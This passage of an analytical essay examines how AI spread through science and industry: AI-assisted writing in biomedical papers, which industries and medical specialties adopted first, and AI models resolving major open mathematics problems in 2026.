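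The proposed explanation is ease of use. To test it, the analysis compares papers that name ready-made tools, such as ChatGPT, with papers that name underlying algorithms, such as the transformer. The tool papers were spread much more evenly across fields, with a Gini coefficient of 0.451, compared with 0.656 for the algorithm papers. They also had fewer authors on average (3.05 compared with 4.32), and only 19.8% had an author from a computer science department, compared with 37.6% of the algorithm papers. One would expect these differences if a chat interface replaces a specialist collaborator.

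However, the evidence for three distinct waves is weaker than it looks. The analysis used three predefined waves, each with its own list of search terms, so it could measure their growth but not test whether there were three. A single term, "neural networks", accounts for 95% of the deep learning papers. Researchers were using that term decades before deep learning became practical, so much of the supposed wave consists of older and simpler methods.

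The different starting years also exaggerate the contrast. The deep learning estimate averages the boom after 2012 with many slow years before it, whereas the generative AI estimate begins much closer to that technology's boom. Moving the starting year for generative AI from one end of its range to the other doubles the estimated growth rate. Peak rates give a fairer comparison. Generative AI's peak rate was still the highest, but it was less than twice that of deep learning. Generative AI was also growing from a small base. Slightly over 40,000 papers mentioned it in 2024, about 5% of the 828,000 that mentioned any kind of AI.

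Ease of use cannot explain most of those papers. Of the 113,450 generative AI papers in the dataset, 84,367 were about algorithms and 16,674 about ready-made tools. The algorithm papers were even more concentrated in a few fields than deep learning papers were, and about as likely to have a computer scientist among their authors. Most of the growth therefore looks like a continuation of earlier, technically demanding research. Ease of use better explains the growth in the social sciences, where papers about tools led the increase.

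A paper that names ChatGPT may discuss it without using it. A philosopher who writes alone about whether chatbots understand language would count as a small team using a generative AI tool without help from computer scientists. So the smaller teams could reflect discussion of these tools as much as use of them.

Word searches also pick up terms with unrelated meanings. In pharmacology, GPT is also an old name for a liver enzyme, and a neural network in neuroscience may be made of living cells, so Méndez Isla and colleagues excluded both terms from the fields concerned. The first search for generative AI in *This Time Is Different* returned many engineering papers about electrical transformers, which share a name with a type of AI model. Researchers can remove these mistakes once they notice them, but separating papers that use a method from those that only discuss it requires reading what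 each paper did. Castro-Torres and colleagues had a language model do this, but their published results do not separate generative AI from other methods. So there is good evidence that interest in generative AI rose across many fields after 2022, but much less evidence about how many of them had begun using it to answer research questions.

### Writing spread faster than research methods

Scientists who use a chatbot to polish their English rarely mention it in their papers, so a search for AI terms misses nearly all of this use. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026).

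Changes in vocabulary can reveal AI-assisted writing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied nearly 1.2 million open-access papers from 2017 to 2025. They started with 379 words that became unusually common after chatbots arrived, from the conspicuous "delves" to the ordinary "these". They extended each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate how often it would have appeared without AI.

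Let *β* be the share of papers written or edited with AI. If a word appears in a share *p* of unaided papers and a share *m* of aided ones, the share of all papers containing it is

*q* = (1 − *β*)·*p* + *β*·*m*

Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it cannot be more than 1, so

*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The share of abstracts written with AI help was therefore at least 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. To get a tighter estimate, the researchers used groups of words large enough that almost every AI-aided abstract should contain at least one of them, which brings the minimum close to the true share. In simulations with a known share, the method's error was always less than two percentage points.

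Among full biomedical papers, an estimated 19% showed signs of AI-assisted writing in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. By December 2025 the share had reached 89%. If the ceiling is 100%, the three yearly figures imply a logistic growth rate of about 1.3 per year, somewhat faster than Iowa's switch to hybrid corn. AI was far less common as a research method. In 2024, around 4% of works in the life and health sciences reported AI methods in their abstracts. This figure and the 52% for writing come from different collections of papers, and abstracts often leave out AI methods that the papers used, but neither problem could explain such a large gap.

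The 89% figure does not show how much of the text AI wrote, because editing a single paragraph may be enough to add a telltale word. In random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She looked for whole passages written by AI. A detection program found at least one in 12.4% of the 2025 articles he checked from 13 major journals, but in almost none from 2021 to 2024. The two results are compatible, because the journals differ from Holzwarth and colleagues' sample and a detector can miss light editing. Most authors may be using AI to edit their text, and a much smaller group to write parts of it.

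The vocabulary method also depends heavily on the estimate of what people would have written without AI. In one version of the calculation, at least one of the chosen words appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which implied that 68% of the 2025 papers had AI help. If people had picked up these words from each other, and 88% of unaided papers now contained one, the estimate would fall to about 58%. Some authors may instead avoid words known as signs of AI, which would make the estimate too low. Survey results give the estimate some support. More than 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used language models for help with writing.

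AI-assisted writing is the clearest recorded example of a wave. Its use rose in every section of biomedical papers from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall (2026) tracked 80 terms through 1.25 million MDPI articles and found similar increases across science, including outside biomedicine, up to 2024. Some of the terms became less common in 2025 while others kept rising, so methods that rely on a fixed word list will need regular updating.

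The single-technology view predicts this shared start. A chatbot trained on general text can edit a paper on dentistry or geology without a dataset from either field, and the author can check the result by reading it. Still, use grew faster in some fields than in others. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured it in 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. By then, according to the figures that Holzwarth and colleagues quote from that study, AI had altered the text of about 23% of computer science preprint abstracts but only 9% of abstracts in the Nature family of journals.

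Differences between countries were even larger. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of South Korean biomedical papers in 2025 were written with AI help, compared with 28% of British ones. The estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for the rest of the world. Griliches found that farmers adopted hybrid seed faster where it gave them a larger gain, and the same explanation fits here, since authors working in a second language have more to gain from help with their writing. Missing tools may also hold some fields back. Thelwall suggests that fields with low uptake may need specialist support, such as software that can translate complex formulae reliably.

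## Which fields and industries adopt first, and do data explain the order?

AI use accelerated in most research fields at about the same time, but some fields still use it far more than others. Similarly, steam power, electricity and computers each became available to many industries at once, but some industries adopted them decades before others. The theory economists developed to explain this pattern is the most detailed version of the intermediate view, and it treats data as only one of several things a user needs.

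### General-purpose technologies

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) that improvements in a general-purpose technology and inventions by its users encourage each other. A better microchip, for example, makes existing hearing aids cheaper and also lets engineers design new kinds. Those designs increase demand for chips, which gives chip makers a reason to improve them further. But each side gets only part of the benefit from its own spending, so both tend to invest too little, and the technology spreads more slowly than would be best for everyone.

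The standard example of such a delay is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. A typical factory had a steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners who just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor saved little. The big gains came from giving every machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. That usually required a new factory, and few owners would scrap a sound old one. Fast-growing industries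 had the best opportunity to switch early because they were building new factories anyway.

Economic statistics can miss what firms build during such a delay, a pattern Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to cleaning up records and redesigning procedures around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees are building something valuable that the accounts leave out. If the ten then return to production and the firm makes 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. The statistics first understate the technology's benefit and later overstate it, because part of the later gain is a return on the uncounted work.

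A small model shows what order of adoption the theory predicts. Let *q* be the quality of the general technology, *v* the yearly value that a field gets from each unit of quality, and *c* the yearly cost of the data, skills and reorganisation it needs. The field adopts the technology once *v*·*q* exceeds *c*. If quality starts at *q*₀ and grows at a continuous rate *g*, that happens after

*t* = ln(*c* / (*v*·*q*₀)) / *g* years.

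Fields where the cost of adoption is low relative to its value adopt first. Good data reduce the cost, but so do trained staff, and a field with a lot to gain may adopt early despite poor data. The gap between fields also depends on how fast the technology improves. If the ratio of cost to value is ten times higher in one field than in another, the two adopt about 17 years apart when quality doubles every five years, but only about 3 years apart when it doubles every year. Fields can therefore adopt a fast-improving technology at nearly the same time even if their ratios differ widely.

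Research may be a special case, because AI can help people make discoveries as well as products. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern borrowed Griliches's description of hybrid corn as a method of inventing, and argued that deep learning may be one that works across many fields. They expected companies to compete for control of large datasets. In a 2022 paper, Stefano Bianchini, Moritz Müller and Pierre Pelletier called AI an emerging "general method of invention". If the method is available to everyone, scientists who have suitable data and know how to use the method should adopt it first.

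### Skills and data in research

Jian Gao and Dashun Wang of Northwestern University compared how much each discipline could gain from AI with how much AI it teaches. Their study covered nearly 75 million papers from 1960 to 2019, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024). They represented each discipline's research tasks with verb-noun pairs from its papers, such as "identify gene" in biology, and AI's capabilities with similar pairs from AI papers and patents. The more the two sets of pairs overlapped, the larger the potential benefit. To measure training, they counted references to AI papers in 4.2 million university syllabuses.

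Nearly every discipline could benefit from AI, but only computer science, mathematics and engineering taught enough of it to match their potential. Potential also varied within disciplines. Tasks in biological systems research, which models organisms by computer, were four times as likely to benefit as tasks in other parts of biology, such as horticulture. Outside computer science, AI papers written with computer scientists were increasing faster than those written without them. Researchers were apparently relying on computer scientists for skills that their own disciplines did not teach.

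This suggests a shortage of skills, but the measure of potential doesn't account for whether a field has enough data. People in two fields can describe the same task in the same words even if only one field has recorded enough examples to train a model. The set of papers also ends in 2019, three years before ChatGPT made some of these skills less necessary.

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, studied individual scientists in all fields from 1980 to 2020. They paired scientists who had started using AI with others who had not, then estimated which characteristics best predicted the adopter in each pair. In a model of this type, the probability that scientist 1 is the adopter is

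e^(*β*·*x*₁ + *f*) / (e^(*β*·*x*₁ + *f*) + e^(*β*·*x*₂ + *f*))

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two scientists' characteristics, *β* is the weight of those characteristics, and *f* is everything the pair share, such as their field and the AI methods available at the time. Since e^*f* appears in every term, it cancels out, so the researchers did not have to measure how ready each field was for AI.

Scientists were more likely to adopt AI if they had previously worked with computer scientists, experienced AI users or early-career researchers, or if their institution had a strong record of AI research. Local access to high-performance computing was associated with adoption only in chemistry and the medical sciences. About half of the adopters kept using AI. They seemed less likely to do so if their early projects had too many computer scientists, perhaps because the other scientists never learned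 to do the work themselves.

These results are good evidence that people matter, because scientists in the same field can often use the same public data but still make different choices. The method cancels out whatever a whole field shares, including its public databases, so it cannot show that data don't matter or explain why one field adopted AI before another.

In a 2023 survey by the journal *Nature*, which Bianchini and colleagues cite, 80% of scientists who had tried AI named a lack of skills as an obstacle to using it more, while 35% named computing resources and 30% named data. But most of the scientists who had never tried it said it was not useful for their research. Some of them may have had no suitable data to train a model on, in which case the 30% figure understates how often a lack of data prevents adoption.

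Data look more important when researchers compare topics within a field. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication, Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI. It identified about 311,000 (0.75%) of 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a second model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how widely samples of AI papers and other papers spread in that space.

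The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. They were more tightly clustered in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Because this compares two groups of papers, it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by nearly 5%. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much AI research it attracted. The availability of data did seem to matter, since scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with plenty of data.

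Hao and colleagues also found that, each year, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other researchers and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but the adopters may still have been better funded or more ambitious. If AI does help careers this much, scientists have a reason to choose topics that already have data over topics where they would have to collect it.

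The link between data and AI use may have other causes, since a topic with a large database often also has agreed questions, good software and people trained in statistics. The link is still the most direct evidence from research that data affect where people use AI. Bianchini and colleagues' results help explain who starts using it.

### The order among industries

Governments survey businesses about whether they use AI. In the table below, the American figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the Finnish figures come from *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026) by Tilastokeskus, Finland's statistics office. The figures for the European Union (EU) come from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, and those for Türkiye come from Milliyet's *Türkiye yapay zekayı en çok bilişimde,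 en az inşaatta kullanıyor* (2026).

| Share of firms using AI | US, May 2026 | EU, 2025 | Finland, spring 2026 | Türkiye, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 39.7% | over 60% | 96% | 57–64% |
| Professional services | – | 40% | 79% | – |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | – | – | 30.2% |
| Trade | about 14% (retail) | – | 71% (wholesale) | 12.7% |
| Transport and storage | – | generally below 12% | 36% | 9.7% |
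| Construction | – | generally below 12% | 32% | 6.9% |
| All industries covered | 19.8% | 20.0% | 55% | 14% |

The American total had reached 25.0% by the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

The levels in different columns are hard to compare, partly because the American survey includes very small employers while the EU's leaves out firms with fewer than ten people. The wording of the question also matters. In September 2025, about 12% of American companies with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI in "producing goods or services". The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and by February 2026 about 30% said yes (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Only about one in ten American firms replied during the most detailed round of questions.

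The order of industries is more reliable than the adoption levels, because it is similar in every country. Information businesses come first, followed by professional services and finance, with transport and construction near the bottom. The middle of the ranking is less certain. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses AI spending records from the business payments company Ramp, and ranks manufacturing third of seven industries and health care fifth. In the Census Bureau's survey, however, manufacturing lags and health care is slightly above average.

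This order roughly matches how digital each industry's work already was. In the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the firms combining AI with cloud computing and the analysis of large datasets are mainly large or in knowledge-intensive industries, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) found that firms using AI relied more on digitised information and cloud computing than other firms. Younger firms were also more likely to use AI than older ones of the same size and industry. That fits David's account of electrification, since a new firm has fewer old systems to replace.

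However, digital work may encourage AI use for reasons other than data. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that among American firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology. Production, distribution and sourcing are the least common uses. Workers most often use generative AI for writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). An estate agent doesn't need a database to ask a chatbot to improve an advertisement. Information companies and consultancies may lead simply because writing makes up much more of their work than it does in trades such as bricklaying.

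Finland provides some evidence that firms no longer need much data of their own to start using AI. In spring 2026, 55% of Finnish firms used AI but only 51% did any data analytics, so at least some used AI without analysing data. In the OECD a year earlier, data analysis was much more common than AI (37.7% of firms compared with 20.3%), according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному*. AI use in Finland had also risen by 17 percentage points in a year, and better company records are unlikely to have caused such a fast rise. Finnish builders now report slightly more AI use than Turkish banks and insurers, although the builders' data are probably no better. The level of use thus depends heavily on country and year, even though the order of industries stays much the same.

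Adoption has so far had little measurable effect on these businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. A larger share of their firms (69%) used AI than in the official surveys, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

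That might be the flat part of a J-curve. But the theory predicts a later gain only if firms are making complementary investments now, and there is little sign that they are. In North Carolina, most businesses that use AI have made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. They are like the factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept the overhead shafts. Kristina McElheran, who studies AI adoption in firms, told MIT Sloan that when one part of a system changes, the rest has to keep up.

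### Radiology

Medicine allows a closer comparison, because different specialties work under the same regulator and often in the same hospitals. In radiology, the DICOM standard has given scanners from different manufacturers a common image format since 1993, so hospitals had years of digital scans by the time deep learning could use them. Most scans came with a radiologist's written report, from which researchers could derive labels.

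*Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) analyses the 1,430 AI devices, most of them software, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised from 1995 to 2025. Up to 2015, the FDA authorised about two a year, and 36% of them were in radiology. Radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022, then fell to 77.5% in 2023–2025, when the FDA was authorising 264 devices a year. As in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, the data existed well before the boom, which came only after the methods improved.

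Like radiologists, pathologists diagnose disease from images, but they have traditionally looked at glass slides through a microscope, and many laboratories still do not scan their slides. The FDA list contains only nine pathology devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The same kinds of neural network can analyse both scans and slides, so the large gap between radiology and pathology is hard to explain by the difficulty of the task. Psychiatrists, who diagnose mainly by talking to patients, have no authorised AI devices.

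Business and regulation probably widened the gap. Scanner manufacturers could sell AI as an extra for machines that hospitals already owned, whereas most pathology laboratories would first have had to buy a slide scanner. Lee and Youn found that the odds of winning authorisation outside radiology were about five times as high for start-ups, which have no scanner business to protect, as for established companies. Of all the devices, 96% were authorised through a route that requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Each authorised radiology product therefore made the next one easier to authorise.

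Authorisation is weak evidence that hospitals use a device, and weaker evidence that patients benefit, since this route often requires no new clinical trial. The best evidence that AI affects care comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, sent most low-risk images to one radiologist, and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and reduced readings by 44%.

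Because the trial was randomised, it provides much stronger evidence of impact than anything in the business surveys. But it covers only one use, and finding more cancers does not necessarily save lives, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. Nobody has run a comparable trial for most of the other devices on the FDA list.

### Other explanations for the order

Companies that considered AI and decided against it cite a lack of skills more often than a lack of data. Kosmo's *Immer mehr Firmen nutzen KI* reports official German figures from November 2026. Of the German companies in this group, 65% lacked knowledge and 41% had problems with the availability or quality of data. Privacy concerns (61%), uncertainty about the legal consequences (60%) and incompatible equipment or software (47%) were also more common than data problems, while 36% found AI too expensive.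 Missing expertise was also the most common reason in the EU in 2025, at 70%, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* by the AI Council at BCCI.

The 41% understates the role of data in these answers, because privacy law and incompatible software can also stop a company from using its records. The companies that answered are also unusual in having considered AI, which only 18% of German non-users had ever done. When the US Census Bureau asked a similar question of all firms with no plans to use AI, the most common answer was that AI did not apply to their business.

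Companies may not discover how poor their data are until they try to use them. Finland has one of the highest rates of AI use in Europe, yet its medium-sized companies are the most likely in the EU to name a lack of data as a barrier. About 10% do so, compared with 6.5% across the EU, according to *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026).

Profit explains part of the difference between large and small firms. Much of the cost of preparing data and reorganising work is fixed, so a large firm can spread it over more sales. In the OECD, 52% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all firms with at least ten employees. Large firms also tend to have more data and more specialists, so comparing firms by size does not isolate the effect of profit. In the United States, firms with one to four employees now use AI slightly more often than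 those with five to nine, which suggests that ready-made tools have made the fixed cost less of an obstacle.

Regulation does not explain the order of industries well. Finance has strict rules but is near the top, and American health care is slightly above the national average. Regulation may have more effect on what these industries use AI for. A clinic can use AI to draft letters without asking the FDA, but a company usually needs authorisation to sell diagnostic software.

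Firms use AI more in marketing than in production, possibly because mistakes matter less there. A dull advertisement does little harm and someone can read it before it goes out, while a mistake on a production line may stop a factory. But marketing also involves more writing, which could explain the same difference, and the survey data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

Most evidence on the order of adoption is correlational, and the possible causes tend to occur together. A typical software company has digital records, skilled staff, work that consists largely of text and code, and automatic tests that catch many mistakes, while a typical building firm has few of these. Any one of these advantages would lead the software company to adopt first, so comparing more countries would not show how much each contributes.

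A case in which only one condition changes much would be more informative. As more pathology laboratories scan their slides, they will have far more digital images but the same regulator and much the same staff. If data are the main obstacle, the number of authorised pathology devices should rise fastest for the diseases whose slides laboratories digitise first.

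## Why did mathematics change so quickly in 2026?

Between May and November 2026, AI models settled dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. The published literature had been available for decades, the leading proof-checking software was more than ten years old, and mathematicians had been slower than most researchers to take up AI. The models had changed far more than the literature or the software, which favours the single-technology view. But the same models had no comparable effect on most other fields, and researchers in few other fields can check an answer as completely as mathematicians can.

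### A late start

Before 2025, mathematics was the main exception to the spread of AI methods through research, and mathematicians rarely used AI even for writing. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had modified no more than 9% of the writing in mathematics papers up to September 2024, less than half the level in computer science.

Mathematicians once had little reason to use AI models for research. As recently as 2023, the best models struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models began to experiment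 with them. But Olympiad problems have known answers. In January 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's podcast *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that an Olympiad gold medal was still a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve.

The share of new mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledged using AI then rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. That August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. If the share acknowledging AI use eventually reaches 100%, this rise implies a logistic growth rate of about 6 per year, roughly six times the rate of Iowa's switch to hybrid corn.

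Two data points are not enough to establish a curve, and acknowledgements depend on authors' willingness to disclose AI use as well as on the use itself. Few scientists in other fields disclose AI help with writing, so the true figures were probably higher in both months, and part of the rise may come from a change in etiquette. Etiquette is a less likely explanation for the 6%, because authors who credit AI with part of the research give up some of the credit.

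### The main results

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, for a given number of points on a plane, arranging them in a regular grid gives essentially the most pairs that are exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model used advanced number theory to find less symmetric patterns with many more such pairs, as Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. Within a week, human mathematicians had adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

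The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a formula passes a certain test from calculus, a second formula of the same kind can always reverse it. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false for lists of three or more numbers. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it.

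Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released a proof in October. It settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. The other half, showing that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, was still open in late November. A committee of outside experts accepted the existence proof, but reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

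Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true minimum to be 2. In October an OpenAI model found a method with an exponent of 2.25, and in November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better. With the new method, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. According to thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice.

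The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, would limit how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from a smooth estimate. That limit depends on where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, which would keep the error to roughly √*x*. In October an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows an error of roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, that is an error of about 100 trillion, compared with about 100 million under the full hypothesis.

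On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. In a note reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he chose a simpler setting to imitate and guided Claude to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

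Theoretical computer science changed at the same time. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that some algebraic expressions are easy to describe but cannot be calculated quickly. His standard example, the permanent, has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers calculate the determinant easily. Claude proved the conjecture in November, in a 70-page paper. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua told Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools Claude chose.

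### How many open problems fell?

Famous examples could mislead, so a count needs a list of problems chosen without AI's successes in mind. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tried several older lists, including the one David Hilbert published in 1900, and concluded that discovery had probably accelerated but was hard to measure. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) made a larger count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

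Ranking problems by mentions removes most of the room for cherry-picking, but it favours problems with a recognised name and a large literature. Models have the most training data on those problems, so the success rate may be lower for obscure ones. The count also includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI.

OpenAI's release of 6 October offers a different kind of evidence because it included the number of problems attempted. The company had given a model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. The average result took the equivalent of three hours' computing on OpenAI's public service, which Leech and colleagues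 price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result counting failures was about eleven times higher, which is still cheap for problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

Counterexamples made up 21% of the October results. Among the 300 problems most often mentioned, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. AI's success therefore did not come mainly from problems like the Jacobian conjecture, where a counterexample found by luck is easy to confirm.

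Many mathematicians doubt that solved problems are the right measure of progress. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that companies using open problems as tests could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had signed it by early October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but had no doubt that some uses would follow if people came to understand the ideas. The reuse of the unit distance technique within a week shows that this can happen quickly. The Riemann proof will take longer, since nobody yet fully understands it.

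### Did the literature hold mathematics back?

New data does not easily explain why the change came in 2026. Mathematicians had published most of the relevant papers long before then, and earlier models had read much the same material. The literature still mattered, because a model can only combine existing ideas if somebody has written them down. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician who examined the quasi-Riemann proof, found many ideas in it that people had toyed with but never managed to combine, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. But his first impression was that the full Riemann proof was completely different, so combining known ideas may not explain the biggest result.

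Better lists of problems are one exception. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems that Erdős posed, some so vaguely that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that he and the site's users moved 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though some of the solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed. Such lists give AI developers hundreds of ready-made targets, but they cannot explain the most important results, because the Riemann hypothesis was stated precisely from the start.

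AI companies may also have generated new training problems or bought them from experts, as Millidge described, but outsiders do not know how much mathematical material the companies added before May.

### Were proof assistants essential?

Mathematicians can write proofs in a language called Lean, which makes them spell out every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician first states the claim, defining an even number as twice some whole number. She writes the two numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*, then shows that their sum equals 2(*k* + *m*). A small core program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic or from a theorem already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Most of those theorems are in Mathlib, a shared library that mathematicians have built over years.

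The program cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so people still have to read that part, though this can be a small job. The quasi-Riemann paper is 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

The main results of 2026 depended on Lean to very different degrees.

| Result | How people established that it was right |
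|---|---|
| Unit distance (May) | Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | Anyone could check the formula with routine algebra |
| Yang–Mills existence (October) | A computer checked the proof and five experts reviewed it |
| Matrix multiplication (October–November) | Outside researchers re-proved the faster method, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean |
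| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Several proof checkers confirmed the Lean code, with no written proof to read |

The unit distance result is the best evidence that mathematicians did not need a complete formal library first. It relies on a theorem of number theory that was not in Mathlib and whose proof takes more than 100 pages. The company Logical Intelligence could therefore formalise only the statement that the theorem implies the counterexample, according to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. After a year of work on the missing theory, the easier half was nearly complete.

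OpenAI also did not need Lean to find the ten results it published on 1 August. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the formal versions came afterwards. In June, a project called First Proof relied on human judgement alone. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers from four AI systems, and that at least one system's answer passed for seven of the ten problems.

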